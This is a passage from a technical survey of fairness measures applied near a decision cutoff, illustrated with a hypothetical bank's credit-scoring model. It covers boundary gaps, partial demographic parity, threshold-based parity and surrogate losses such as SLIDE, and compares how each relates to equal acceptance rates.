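A more basic objection is that people with indistinguishable test scores may still do the job differently. Aguinis, Cortina and Goldberg (1998), in *A New Procedure for Computing Equivalence Bands in Personnel Selection*, note that few tests explain more than a quarter of the variation in job performance. They calculate how far apart two performance ratings must be to differ reliably, then use the relation between test and performance to convert that distance into test points. When the test predicts performance well (a correlation of 0.60) and the ratings are very reliable (0.95), the band is 0.53 points wide on a five-point test. When the correlation is 0.20 and the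 reliability of the ratings is 0.60, the band is 4.47 points wide, so nearly everyone is borderline. *A Clarifying Note on Differences* (2000), by the same authors, answers critics who preferred the narrower bands based on the test alone, and advises employers to use those bands only when they have no data on performance.

Neither formula applies directly to a credit model, which gives the same applicant the same score every time. The nearest equivalent is to retrain the model and see which applicants' decisions change. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) redraws the outcomes in the training data and shows that individual cases cross the decision boundary from one draw to the next. In medical AI, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that small variations in training changed the predictions for individual patients, even though the models' overall performance was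 statistically indistinguishable. A bank could train 100 such models and call an applicant borderline if between 10 and 90 of them accept her. This definition avoids the problem of scale, and it can include an applicant with an unusual file whose score is far from the cutoff.

Few people might count as borderline if the term means people about whom similarly accurate models disagree. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found that such models agreed about individual prisoners much more often than in the theoretical worst case.

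Measuring reliability and retraining models both detect only random error. A flaw that lowers every group B applicant's score by 25 points does so every time, so the scores look just as reliable and the retrained models still agree.

### One side of the cutoff or both

Kim and colleagues use a band that runs from the cutoff to τ above it, so it contains only people the bank accepts. In the example, the band includes 60 people from A and 40 from B, and omits the 150 people who narrowly missed the cutoff. Kim and colleagues also define a mirror image of their surrogate, which rises between −τ and 0 instead of between 0 and τ, but they use it only to check how closely the surrogate approximates the true count. A criterion based on the band from −τ to 0 would cover the people who were narrowly rejected.

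A two-sided band in the example contains 140 people from A and 110 from B. It also lets the bank compare acceptance rates among borderline applicants, which are always 100 percent or zero in a one-sided band. But adding the two sides together can hide a disparity. If each group has 100 people in the band, and 80 of those from A but only 20 of those from B are above the cutoff, the shares in the band are equal, but the acceptance rates are 80 percent for A and 20 percent for B. The bank should therefore also count each side separately.

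A one-sided band makes sense when fairness matters only on one side of the threshold. For example, the hospital that Le Nhat and colleagues describe wants comparable treatment for all patients above a critical level of risk, so its band has no upper limit.

### How many people the band contains

A narrow band may contain too few people to measure anything. Suppose group A has 10,000 people and group B has 500, with 5 percent of each in the band. That is 500 people from A and 25 from B. The 95 percent margin of error for the difference between the two shares is

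1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95/10,000 + 0.05 × 0.95/500) ≈ 0.02

or about 2 percentage points either way. For the difference in acceptance rates inside the band, when both rates are near 50 percent, it is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/500 + 0.5 × 0.5/25) ≈ 0.20

or about 20 points. The bank could accept 60 percent of borderline applicants from A and 45 percent of those from B, and the difference might still be chance. More data on group A would hardly help, as nearly all the error comes from the 25 people in B. To halve the margin, the bank would need about 119 borderline people from B, or almost five times as many. It could also widen the band:

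| Share of each group in the band | People from B | Margin for the difference in shares | Margin for the difference in acceptance inside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | ±2.0 points | ±20 points |
| 10% | 50 | ±2.7 points | ±14 points |
| 20% | 100 | ±3.6 points | ±10 points |

Widening the band brings in people farther from the threshold, so no width is best for every purpose. Charpentier and colleagues call the choice of levels and thresholds normative, warn that a poor choice can hide disparities outside the monitored region, and recommend reporting the choice and the results under alternatives. *Towards Threshold Invariant Fair Classification* (2020) shows how results can depend on this choice. The gap between groups varies as the cutoff on predicted probability moves from 0.3 to 0.7, though less for models trained with the paper's constraints.

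Kim and colleagues used τ to control the smoothness of the surrogate, and they measured fairness over the whole population. Their results changed little for values of τ between 0.01 and 0.2, but this does not show that width has little effect.

A bank should choose its main width before it sees any results, so that it can't pick the width that gives the best-looking results. It should then report the same measures at half and at twice that width, each with its margin of error and the number of people from each group.

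## Measuring fairness within the chosen range

Once a bank has chosen a band, it can count how many people from each group fall in it, compare how often it accepts them, or compare their scores. Some of these measures can be zero, their best value, while the groups' acceptance rates still differ by 15 percentage points, so the bank needs to know which results guarantee equal acceptance rates, and under what conditions.

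### The boundary gap

For a strip that extends τ above the cutoff, the boundary gap of Kim and colleagues is

|P(0 ≤ f(X) ≤ τ | Z = A) − P(0 ≤ f(X) ≤ τ | Z = B)|

In the example, it is 6 − 4 = 2 percentage points.

Everyone the bank accepts scores either within this strip or above it. The acceptance gap, before taking the absolute value, is therefore the sum of two differences:

P(f(X) ≥ 0 | Z = A) − P(f(X) ≥ 0 | Z = B)
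= [P(0 ≤ f(X) ≤ τ | Z = A) − P(0 ≤ f(X) ≤ τ | Z = B)]
+ [P(f(X) > τ | Z = A) − P(f(X) > τ | Z = B)]

In the example, this is 15 = 2 + 13. The boundary gap limits only the 2. The other difference, here 13, can be large even when the boundary gap is zero, and it can cancel a nonzero boundary gap. The table shows both cases using different numbers for group B, still with 1,000 people in each group.

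| | Clear accepts | Narrow accepts | All accepted | Boundary gap | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 390 | 60 | 450 | | |
| Group B in the original example | 260 | 40 | 300 | 2 points | 15 points |
| Group B with as many narrow accepts as A | 240 | 60 | 300 | 0 points | 15 points |
| Group B with as many accepts as A | 350 | 100 | 450 | 4 points | 0 points |

If the bank judged models by the boundary gap alone, it would prefer one that accepts 240 people from B clearly and 60 narrowly to one that accepts 350 clearly and 100 narrowly, even though the second would give loans to 150 more people from B.

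The boundary gap is also how much the acceptance gap would change if the bank raised its cutoff to just above τ, here from 15 points to 13. A boundary gap of zero therefore means that the acceptance gap would be the same with the cutoff at either end of the strip, but that gap could be 0 points or 15.

The boundary gap may also be small just because the strip is narrow. The gap can't exceed the larger of the two shares, which is 6 percent in the example. Dividing one share by the other avoids this problem. Group B has two thirds as many narrow accepts as group A (40 to 60) and two thirds as many clear accepts (260 to 390). B therefore does equally badly relative to A in both ranges, and the clear accepts contribute more to the acceptance gap only because there are more of them.

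### Acceptance rates inside a two-sided band

A bank that includes people on both sides of the cutoff can compare the rates at which it accepts borderline applicants. If the band extends τ on either side, the measure is

|P(f(X) ≥ 0 | −τ ≤ f(X) ≤ τ, Z = A) − P(f(X) ≥ 0 | −τ ≤ f(X) ≤ τ, Z = B)|

In the example, the bank accepts 60 of 140 borderline applicants from A (43 percent) and 40 of 110 from B (36 percent), a difference of about 6.5 points. With so few people in the band, the 95 percent margin of error is about 12 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The overall acceptance gap of 15 points has a margin of error of only about 4 points.

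Equal acceptance rates inside the band do not guarantee equal acceptance rates overall. Suppose group B has 240 clear accepts, 60 narrow accepts and 80 narrow rejects. The bank then accepts 60 of 140 borderline applicants from each group. Both this measure and the boundary gap are zero, but the bank accepts 45 percent of A and 30 percent of B overall. Equal overall rates do not guarantee equal rates inside the band either. If group B instead has 350 clear accepts, 100 narrow accepts and 70 narrow rejects, its overall acceptance rate is the same as A's, but its rate inside the band is 59 percent, compared with 43 percent for A.

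The measure can also get worse when a group's position improves. Suppose that 70 of group B's clear rejects pay off some of their debts, raising their scores to just below the cutoff. No one has lost a loan, and 70 people are closer to getting one. But the bank now accepts 40 of 180 borderline applicants from B, so B's acceptance rate in this range drops from 36 to 22 percent. Counting applicants separately on each side of the cutoff would show why the rate fell.

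### Strong partial demographic parity

He and colleagues select people by rank within their own group. The user chooses an interval I = [α, β), which includes α but not β. With I = [25%, 50%), the measure covers the second-highest-scoring quarter of each group. The violation of strong partial demographic parity is the largest difference between these people's acceptance rates that any cutoff θ would produce:

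max over θ of |P(f(X) > θ | Z = A, rank in I) − P(f(X) > θ | Z = B, rank in I)|

Strong partial parity holds when this maximum is zero, which means the scores of people in the interval have the same distribution in both groups. If the interval runs from 0 to 100 percent, the formula becomes the one for strong demographic parity. With more than two groups, He and colleagues use the largest violation between any pair.

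The formula refers only to people in the interval, but an identity in the paper's appendix connects it to the acceptance rate of the whole group. Let r be the share of a group that the bank accepts at some cutoff. Then the share it accepts among the group's members in the interval is

[min(r, β) − min(r, α)] / (β − α)

The bank accepts people from the highest score down, so it reaches the interval only after accepting a share α of the group. It accepts nobody in the interval if r is α or less, everyone in it if r is β or more, and a share (r − α)/(β − α) of the people in it if r is between α and β.

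This is enough to prove that strong partial parity equalises acceptance rates when at least one group's rate lies strictly between α and β. Suppose the violation is zero and the bank accepts a share r_A of group A, with α < r_A < β. It then accepts a share (r_A − α)/(β − α) of A's members in the interval, which is strictly between zero and one. Because the violation is zero, it accepts the same share of B's members in the interval. B's acceptance rate, r_B, must therefore also lie strictly between α and β, since the share would be zero if r_B were α or less and one if r_B were β or more. The share for B is then (r_B − α)/(β − α), and because the two shares are equal, r_A = r_B.

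The proof works for any cutoff, so both groups' acceptance rates stay equal when the bank raises or lowers its cutoff, as long as one of the rates is strictly inside the interval. Neither the boundary gap nor ordinary parity at one cutoff guarantees this. If the acceptance rates at the cutoff and at τ above it are both inside the interval, strong partial parity also makes the boundary gap zero, because both groups lose the same share of acceptances when the cutoff rises by τ.

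This guarantee does not apply outside the interval. With I = [25%, 50%), a bank that accepts 20 percent of A and 5 percent of B accepts nobody in the interval from either group. Strong partial parity can then hold exactly, even though A's acceptance rate is four times B's. The same can happen at the edge of the interval, with acceptance rates of 25 and 20 percent.

The proof also needs scores to be continuous, so that no large set of people shares one score. He and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. Suppose a crude model instead gives everyone a score of either 10 or 0, and 40 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B score 10. Everyone who scores 10 has rank 0, because nobody scores higher. Those who score 0 have rank 40 percent in A and 30 percent in B, so they are the only people in the interval from 25 to 50 percent. The violation is zero because they all have the same score,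 but a cutoff of 5 accepts 40 percent of A and 30 percent of B, and both rates are inside the interval.

Decision trees can cause this problem in practice because they sort people into a limited number of categories and give everyone in a category the same score. Charpentier and colleagues break such ties by adding a small random number to each score, as do Le Nhat and colleagues.

### How large a violation is

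The size of the violation is easy to misread because the measure divides by the width of the interval. For the bell-curve scores over ranks 25 to 50 percent, the violation of about 62 points occurs at a cutoff of 614, which would accept 50 percent of A and about 34.5 percent of B. Those rates differ by 15.5 points, about the same as the bank's 15-point acceptance gap, and dividing that difference by the interval's width of 0.25 gives 62.

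By the same conversion, if the user permits a violation of up to κ, the acceptance rates can differ by up to κ(β − α) when both rates lie inside the interval. On census data for predicting income, with an interval from 5 to 30 percent, He and colleagues trained models with κ set to 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01, which allow gaps of up to 2.5, 1.25 and 0.25 percentage points. The trained model can exceed these limits because the training data only approximate the whole population and the algorithm uses a surrogate for the yes-or-no count.

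A tolerance also weakens the guarantee near the ends of the interval. Suppose κ is 0.1 and the interval runs from 25 to 50 percent. If the bank accepts more than 27.5 but less than 47.5 percent of A, its acceptance rate for B must be within 2.5 points of its rate for A. If it accepts 27 percent of A, however, it accepts only 8 percent of A's members in the interval. It can then accept none of B's members in the interval without exceeding the tolerance, and the constraint doesn't limit how few people it accepts from the top quarter of B, so B's acceptance rate could be anything from 0 to 29.5 percent. The user should therefore leave a margin between the expected acceptance rate and each end of the interval.

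A plot can show such problems better than a single number. He and colleagues plot one group's acceptance rate against the other's as the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest. The plot resembles a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a standard chart of a model's performance at every threshold. *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* also uses ROC curves to define fairness constraints for scores whose threshold may vary.

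If the groups have equal acceptance rates at a given cutoff, the corresponding point lies on the diagonal of the plot. Under strong partial parity, the curve follows the diagonal between α and β and can leave it elsewhere. He and colleagues look for a slope close to one inside the interval, and their curves approach this slope as κ decreases. But a curve with a slope of one can run parallel to the diagonal without lying on it. For example, if a bank accepts 40 percent of A and 25 percent of B at one cutoff, and 45 and 30 percent at a lower one, the slope between them is exactly one, but the gap is 15 percentage points at both cutoffs.

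### Weak partial demographic parity

The weak form checks the same people at only one cutoff, the one the bank actually uses. With the cutoff at 0, the violation is

|P(f(X) > 0 | Z = A, rank in I) − P(f(X) > 0 | Z = B, rank in I)|

The acceptance rates of 45 and 30 percent are all the bank needs to compute it, but the result depends heavily on the interval:

| Interval of ranks | Share of A accepted within it | Share of B accepted within it | Violation |
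|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 100% | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 25% to 50% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 30% to 45% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5% to 30% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 45% to 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the interval from 25 to 50 percent, the bank accepts shares of (45 − 25)/25 = 0.8 for A and (30 − 25)/25 = 0.2 for B. For the interval from 5 to 30 percent, it accepts everyone from both groups, so the violation is zero. The measure can range from its best possible value to its worst depending on the interval, even though the decisions about the 2,000 people don't change.

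The earlier proof compares the groups at only one cutoff, so it also applies to the weak form. If the violation is zero and one group's acceptance rate is strictly inside the interval, the two rates are equal. Otherwise, the violation can be zero only if both rates are at or below α or both are at or above β.

This supports the advice of He and colleagues to choose an interval that contains the overall acceptance rate. The overall rate lies between the groups' rates or equals both of them. If it is strictly inside the interval, the groups' rates can't both be at or below α or both at or above β, so a violation of zero guarantees equal acceptance. The bank accepts 37.5 percent of all applicants, so the advice rules out both intervals in the table that give a violation of zero.

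The guarantee depends on the trained model's overall acceptance rate, which may differ from the rate the bank used to choose the interval. After training, the bank should therefore check that the overall rate is still inside the interval.

Weak partial parity is never stricter than ordinary demographic parity, because equal acceptance rates always make its violation zero. When both rates are inside the interval, the violation is the acceptance gap divided by the interval's width. A bank that plans to keep one cutoff could report the acceptance gap instead, which is easier to understand and doesn't depend on the choice of interval. Unlike the acceptance gap, the strong form provides information about nearby cutoffs.

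### Parity at chosen thresholds

Charpentier and colleagues select scores instead of people. The user lists one or more thresholds, and the share of each group that scores at or below each threshold z has to equal the share of the whole population that does:

P(f(X) ≤ z | Z = A) = P(f(X) ≤ z | Z = B) = P(f(X) ≤ z)

If the bank's cutoff is the only threshold, this is ordinary demographic parity. Several thresholds are useful when an institution uses the same score for several decisions, such as admission and scholarships. Charpentier and colleagues also cite pay transparency rules in the European Union and the United Kingdom, which assess fairness at a few points of a distribution by requiring employers to report medians and quartiles.

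In a stricter version, the user also specifies what the shares should be. For example, a bank could require that 62.5 percent of each group score at or below 620, which would fix both acceptance rates at 37.5 percent. The paper measures violations of this version by the largest distance between any group's share and its target, over all groups and thresholds:

max over groups and thresholds of |P(f(X) ≤ z | group) − target share at z|

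In the example, 55 percent of A and 70 percent of B score below the cutoff. Each share is 7.5 points from the target of 62.5 percent, so the violation is 7.5 points, half the 15-point gap in acceptance rates. A reader who takes the violation for the difference between the groups will underestimate the disparity. The measure can also be positive when the groups have equal acceptance rates. If the bank accepted 30 percent of each group, both would miss the target by 7.5 points.

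Parity at two thresholds limits the disparity at cutoffs between them but does not eliminate it. Suppose the bank equalizes the groups' acceptance rates at 610 and 630, and 10 percent of each group scores between those points. Everyone in that range from A could score above 620, and everyone from B below it. A cutoff of 620 would then produce an acceptance gap of 10 percentage points. The gap can't be larger, because equal shares of the groups score above 630 and only people between the two thresholds can create a difference.

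More generally, the acceptance gap at any cutoff between two matched thresholds is at most the share of each group that scores between them. If the bank adds matched thresholds until at most 1 percent of each group scores between any two neighbouring thresholds, the gap will be at most 1 percentage point at every cutoff from the lowest threshold to the highest.

If the groups have equal shares above both the cutoff and the point τ above it, the boundary gap is also zero. Requiring only a zero boundary gap is weaker because the gap compares only the number of people between the two points.

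### Parity over a range of scores

Charpentier and colleagues cover a whole band by requiring the groups' shares to match at every score between two limits, z₁ and z₂. The user also fixes the share of each group at or below each limit. A bank could set the limits at 610 and 630 and require 55 percent of each group to score at or below 610 and 70 percent at or below 630. Every group would then have 15 percent of its members in the band, with the same distribution of scores. Any cutoff from 610 to 630 would accept the same share of each group, between 30 and 45 percent.

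A model that meets this requirement also satisfies strong partial parity over ranks 30 to 45 percent, since the people at those ranks are the ones who score between 610 and 630. But a model could satisfy strong partial parity without meeting the requirement, by giving people at these ranks the same scores in both groups but placing them all between 500 and 520. A cutoff of 620 would then be outside the matched range and might accept 20 percent of A and 5 percent of B. A lender with a fixed cutoff therefore has a reason to specify scores as well as ranks.

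Charpentier and colleagues also report the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the measure of strong demographic parity, which includes disparities outside the band. For the bell-curve scores, it is about 16 points, at a cutoff of 604. Reporting it alongside the measure for the band shows whether the groups have become less alike elsewhere while fairness within the band improved.

### Parity above a threshold

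Le Nhat and colleagues measure violations of parity above a threshold a by the largest difference between the groups' shares at or below any score t from a upwards:

max over t ≥ a of |P(f(X) ≤ t | Z = A) − P(f(X) ≤ t | Z = B)|

The paper calls this tail-unfairness. If a bank's cutoff is at or above *a*, the gap between the groups' acceptance rates can't exceed this number. When the number is zero, the acceptance rates are equal at every such cutoff. In the bell-curve example, setting *a* at the cutoff of 620 gives a tail-unfairness of 15 points, because the gap is 15 points at 620 and shrinks as the cutoff rises.

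Setting the threshold a above the bank's cutoff can make the disparity look smaller. When a is 650, the violation is about 10 points, though the gap in acceptance rates is still 15 points. Even a violation of zero would not protect applicants who score between the cutoff and a. Suppose 20 percent of each group scores above 650, with identical distributions, while 25 percent of A and 10 percent of B score from 620 to 650. The violation is then zero, but the bank again accepts 45 percent of A and 30 percent of B.

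A hospital that can closely monitor only a tenth of its patients could fix p, the share of each group at or below the threshold, at 90 percent, so that a tenth of every group falls above the threshold. In a second version of the criterion, p is free, and the method finds the value that changes the original predictions least. The groups still have equal shares above the threshold, because the condition applies at t = a as well as for larger t, but the user no longer controls how many people are above it.

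Le Nhat and colleagues call their notion complementary to the one based on ranks and say that the two coincide only in a very narrow case. If a share p of each group scores at or below the threshold and the rest have identical score distributions, strong partial parity holds for the top 1 − p of each group. But strong partial parity for those people doesn't ensure that they score above the threshold, because it doesn't determine which scores they receive.

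### Ranking people across groups

None of these measures depends on whether an applicant would repay, but *FairPOT* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proposes one that does. The paper deals with scores that set priorities as well as decide who passes a cutoff. In the paper's example, a hospital may treat a patient with a risk score of 0.7 before one with a score of 0.6, even if both are above the threshold for treatment.

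The starting point is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen person with a positive outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person with a negative one. For a bank, a positive outcome is repayment. The cross-group version, xAUC, takes the two people from different groups. This gives two probabilities. One is the probability that a person from group A who would repay scores higher than a person from group B who would default, and the other is the same with the groups swapped. If they differ, the model is better at ranking one group's repayers above the other group's defaulters.

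The partial version, pxAUC, includes only people whose scores are in the top share α of the whole population, so here α is a share of the pooled ranking. Let t be the lowest score in this top share. The measure for A's repayers is

pxAUC(A over B) = P(score of a repayer from A > score of a defaulter from B | both scores ≥ t)

and the fairness gap is the absolute difference between pxAUC(A over B) and pxAUC(B over A).

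For example, suppose six people are in the top range. Two repayers from A score 680 and 660, and a defaulter from A scores 650. Two repayers from B score 670 and 640, and a defaulter from B scores 630. Both repayers from A outrank the defaulter from B, so pxAUC(A over B) is 1. Only one of the two repayers from B outranks the defaulter from A, so pxAUC(B over A) is 0.5. The gap is 0.5, even though a bank that lent to all six would have accepted three people from each group.

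The gap can also be zero when acceptance rates differ. If every repayer ranks above every defaulter, both probabilities are 1, regardless of how many people come from each group. A bank with such a model could accept 45 percent of A and 30 percent of B without any ranking gap. This is consistent with Hardt and colleagues' objection that demographic parity can rule out a perfect model.

Liu and colleagues define the range as a share of top scorers because practitioners find a share easier to choose than a range of error rates. When a disease affects 3 percent of patients, for instance, doctors may want to examine the 10 percent with the highest scores. A bank that lends to everyone in the top range can also compute the measure from its own records, because it eventually learns which of them repay. If the range extends below the lending cutoff, the bank will lack repayment outcomes for the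 applicants it rejected.

A narrow range can still contain too few people to compare. When there are no pairs for one of the two probabilities, Liu and colleagues set its estimate to zero. Suppose the top range contains repayers from both groups and a defaulter from B, but no defaulter from A. B's repayers then have no defaulters from A to be compared with, so pxAUC(B over A) is zero. The gap could be as large as 1, even though the model has ranked no repayer from B below a defaulter from A. If neither group has a defaulter in the range, both estimates and the gap are zero. The bank should report the number of pairs behind each estimate and leave the measure blank when there are none.

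### Which measures guarantee equal acceptance

The table lists what each measure equalises when the violation is zero. For the measures based on score distributions, it assumes continuous scores.

| Measure | People compared | What is equal across groups | Are acceptance rates equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary gap | Those who score from the cutoff to τ above it | Share of the group in the strip | Not necessarily |
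| Acceptance inside a two-sided band | Those within τ of the cutoff on either side | Acceptance rate inside the band | Not necessarily |
| Strong partial demographic parity | Those in a chosen range of ranks in their own group | Score distribution within the range | Yes, at every cutoff where one group's acceptance rate is strictly inside the range |
| Weak partial demographic parity | Those in a chosen range of ranks in their own group | Acceptance rate within the range at one cutoff | Yes, at that cutoff, if one group's acceptance rate is strictly inside the range |
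| Parity at chosen thresholds | Everyone | Share at or below each threshold | Yes, if the cutoff is one of the thresholds |
| Parity over a range of scores | Everyone, at each score in the range | Share at or below every score in the range | Yes, if the cutoff is in the range |
| Parity above a threshold | Everyone, at each score from the threshold upwards | Share at or below every such score | Yes, if the cutoff is at or above the threshold |
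| Partial cross-group ranking gap | Top-scoring repayers from one group and defaulters from the other | Probability that the repayer scores higher | Not necessarily |

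## Training a model under the constraint

A bank can train its model to fit the data while keeping a fairness measure small. The training algorithm uses a surrogate for the acceptance gap, and the choice of surrogate determines whose scores matter. Some surrogates give the most weight to people far from the cutoff, while others depend only on people close to it.

### Why a count gives no direction

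At each step of training, the algorithm uses the gradient, which shows how a small change in each of the model's weights would alter the quantity it is trying to reduce. That quantity is normally the loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. To include fairness, a bank could reduce this sum instead:

loss + λ × acceptance gap

A larger λ gives fairness more weight.

The acceptance gap has no useful gradient because a small change to the model's parameters usually leaves every decision the same. The gap stays at 15 percentage points until one of the 1,000 applicants from group B crosses the cutoff, and then it jumps by 0.1 points.

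With a surrogate φ in place of the 0-or-1 count, the algorithm works on the surrogate gap:

|average of φ(f(X)) in group A − average of φ(f(X)) in group B|

The table shows how much one person adds to their group's total under three surrogates, with the cutoff at 0 and τ = 0.2.

| Score | True count | Covariance | Hinge | SLIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
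| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 1 |

### Surrogates that grow with distance

Zafar and colleagues proposed the covariance surrogate in *Fairness Constraints*. It limits the covariance between the sensitive attribute and the signed distance from the decision boundary. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* proves that this covariance is proportional to the surrogate gap with φ(x) = x. With two groups, limiting the covariance limits the difference between their average scores. One accepted person with a score of 10 therefore counts as much as 100 accepted people with scores of 0.1 each.

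A model can satisfy this constraint perfectly and still be very unfair. Suppose each group has 100 people. In group A, 50 people score 1 and 50 score −1. In group B, 10 people score 9 and 90 score −1. Both averages are zero, so the covariance is zero too, but the bank accepts 50 percent of A and 10 percent of B.

The hinge surrogate is φ(x) = max(1 + x, 0). It is zero for people who score below −1, but it still grows without limit above the cutoff, so one person with a score of 10 counts as much as 11 people exactly at the cutoff. It also counts some people the bank rejects, such as someone with a score of −0.3, who adds 0.7 to the total.

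The hinge is popular because it works well as a loss. It is never smaller than the 0-or-1 count it replaces, so a model with a small hinge loss also makes few errors. That reasoning fails for a fairness constraint, which subtracts one group's average from the other's, because when both averages are too high, their difference can still be smaller than the true difference.

*Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* explains this failure in general terms. Ignoring absolute values, the acceptance gap equals the surrogate gap plus a remainder, which the paper calls the surrogate-fairness gap. The remainder is the difference between the groups' average errors, where a person's error is their true count minus φ. Training reduces the surrogate gap but does nothing about the remainder. In the example with 100 people per group, the surrogate gap is zero, so the remainder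 is the entire 40-point acceptance gap.

People far from the boundary can make the remainder large if the surrogate is unbounded, since their errors grow with their scores. They can also make results unstable, because the surrogate gap may change a lot when a sample includes a few more of them. If φ stays between 0 and 1, the variance of the surrogate gap can't exceed 1. This limit is loose, but unbounded surrogates have none. The paper's remedies are a bounded, S-shaped surrogate and a procedure that reduces the remainder over repeated rounds of training. In its experiments on three datasets, these generally made results fairer and more stable at similar accuracy.

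### How SLIDE counts people

SLIDE, the surrogate that Kim and colleagues introduced, is also bounded. It is zero up to the cutoff, rises in a straight line to 1 at τ, and stays there:

φ(x) = 0 if x ≤ 0
φ(x) = x/τ if 0 < x ≤ τ
φ(x) = 1 if x > τ

In the bank example, suppose the narrowly accepted applicants' scores are spread evenly between the cutoff and τ, so that each applicant counts as one half on average. SLIDE then counts 390 + 30 = 420 acceptances in group A and 260 + 20 = 280 in group B. The SLIDE gap is 14 percentage points, close to the true 15. SLIDE understates each group's acceptance rate by at most the share of the group that scores between the cutoff and τ, which is 6 percent for A and 4 percent for B.

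A smaller τ makes the surrogate more accurate but leaves fewer people on its sloping part. Kim and colleagues prove that the trained model's acceptance gap approaches the permitted level as the training data grow, if τ shrinks at a suitable rate and people are not too concentrated near the cutoff. For n people, τ can be as large as order √(log n / n) without slowing this convergence, and larger for complex models.

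The SLIDE paper advises discarding the model and using another method if the discrepancy between SLIDE and its mirror image below the cutoff is more than 10 percent of the acceptance gap. In the paper's experiments, the discrepancy averaged 5.4 percent on the Adult data, 8.2 percent on Law and 10.1 percent on Bank, which is slightly over the suggested limit.

### Whose scores SLIDE changes

The gradient of SLIDE depends on its slope, which is 1/τ between the cutoff and τ and zero everywhere else. Write ∇f(x) for the change in the model's weights that raises the score of person x fastest, and let n_A and n_B be the sizes of the groups. Define

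G = (1/n_A) × (sum of ∇f(x) over people from A in the strip) − (1/n_B) × (sum of ∇f(x) over people from B in the strip)

The gradient of the SLIDE gap is then

(s/τ) × G

where s is +1 if group A has the higher SLIDE average and −1 if group B does. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction. If A is ahead, it lowers the scores of A's narrow accepts and raises those of B's.

All 750 accepted applicants in the example contribute to the SLIDE gap, but only the 100 narrow accepts contribute to G. The 650 clear accepts still largely determine s, accounting for 13 of the 14 points by which A is ahead.

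The 150 narrow rejects contribute nothing, and raising the score of a B applicant whom the bank already accepts does not create a new acceptance. The fairness term can therefore directly reduce the gap only by pushing some of A's narrow accepts below the cutoff. B's narrow rejects gain only if the same change in weights also raises their scores. That is likely when they resemble B's narrow accepts, but the surrogate does not ensure it.

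The zero slope also creates a risk at the start of training. If nobody's score is in the strip, the fairness term has no gradient, however large the acceptance gap is.

### When SLIDE and the boundary gap conflict

Kim and colleagues connect this gradient with the boundary gap by replacing the gap's count with a hinge and fixing the band as the set of people in the strip under the current model. They say the gradient of this surrogate is proportional to SLIDE's.

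The derivation is short. With the band fixed, the hinge surrogate for the boundary gap is

|(1/n_A) × (sum of 1 + f(x) over people from A in the band) − (1/n_B) × (sum of 1 + f(x) over people from B in the band)|

Each 1 + f(x) has gradient ∇f(x), so the gradient of the whole expression is t × G, where t is +1 if A has the larger term and −1 if B does. SLIDE's gradient is (s/τ) × G. The two gradients are proportional, but s and t can have different signs because s depends on everyone the bank accepts, while t depends only on people in the band.

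The signs agree in the original example, where A has more acceptances and also more narrow accepts. Now suppose that B has 200 clear accepts and 100 narrow ones, while A still has 390 and 60:

| | Group A | Group B | Group with the larger value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear accepts | 390 | 200 | A |
| Narrow accepts | 60 | 100 | B |
| All accepted | 45% | 30% | A |
| SLIDE average | 0.42 | 0.25 | A, so s = +1 |
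| Hinge total in the band, divided by group size (τ = 0.2) | 0.066 | 0.110 | B, so t = −1 |

Training with SLIDE now lowers the scores of A's narrow accepts and raises those of B's, while training with the boundary-gap surrogate does the opposite. If the surrogate pushes 40 of B's narrow accepts below the cutoff, 60 people from each group remain in the strip, and the boundary gap is zero. But the bank then accepts only 26 percent of B, and the acceptance gap grows from 15 points to 19.

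The true boundary gap would also fall to zero if 40 of B's narrow accepts became clear accepts. The surrogate doesn't reflect this, because it still counts those people as in the band and adds more to B's total as their scores rise. It always pushes down the scores of the group with the larger total in the band.

The fairness term is at its minimum when the groups' SLIDE averages are equal, whatever the boundary gap is. SLIDE is therefore not a method for closing that gap, even though its gradient comes from people near the threshold. Kim and colleagues did not test the boundary gap, even in the appendix.

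A bank that cares about the strip could apply SLIDE twice, once at the cutoff and once at a point τ above it, since equal acceptance rates at both points also close the boundary gap. The bank then can't close the gap by rejecting more people from a group that already has a lower acceptance rate.

### SLIDE's results on the acceptance gap

Kim and colleagues tested SLIDE on three datasets, comparing groups by sex in Adult, by age in Bank and by race in Law. They trained small neural networks on 60 percent of each dataset, used 20 percent for tuning and tested on the rest, with three random splits. For each method they chose λ so that accuracy came close to a fixed level, then compared the acceptance gaps. The table lists each gap followed by the accuracy. Gaps are given as proportions, so .007 is 0.7 percentage points.

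| Dataset | SLIDE | Hinge | Covariance | Another linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | .007 (82.19%) | .013 (82.80%) | .018 (82.11%) | .016 (82.09%) |
| Bank | .013 (90.24%) | .015 (90.07%) | .029 (90.04%) | .016 (89.35%) |
| Law | .008 (82.49%) | .013 (82.51%) | .020 (82.50%) | .014 (82.40%) |

SLIDE has the smallest gap on every dataset. Law gives the clearest comparison with the hinge because the accuracies are almost identical. On Adult, SLIDE roughly halves the gap but is 0.6 points less accurate. On Bank, the difference of .002 is no larger than the standard error of either figure.

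The training procedure may matter as much as the surrogate. The last two columns both use linear surrogates, yet their gaps on Bank differ by .013, while those of SLIDE and the hinge differ by much less. The difference in accuracy may explain part of this. Kim and colleagues also trained several models from random starting points and kept the fairest of those with suitable accuracy, which favours a method whose results vary a lot between starts. But SLIDE also did better than the hinge on average over five starts, so selection alone does not explain its advantage.

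Starting SLIDE from a model already trained with the hinge produced larger gaps than random starts did, at .010 on Adult, .016 on Bank and .014 on Law. These three results suggest that SLIDE is somewhat sensitive to its starting point, although Kim and colleagues conclude from their experiments as a whole that it is not.

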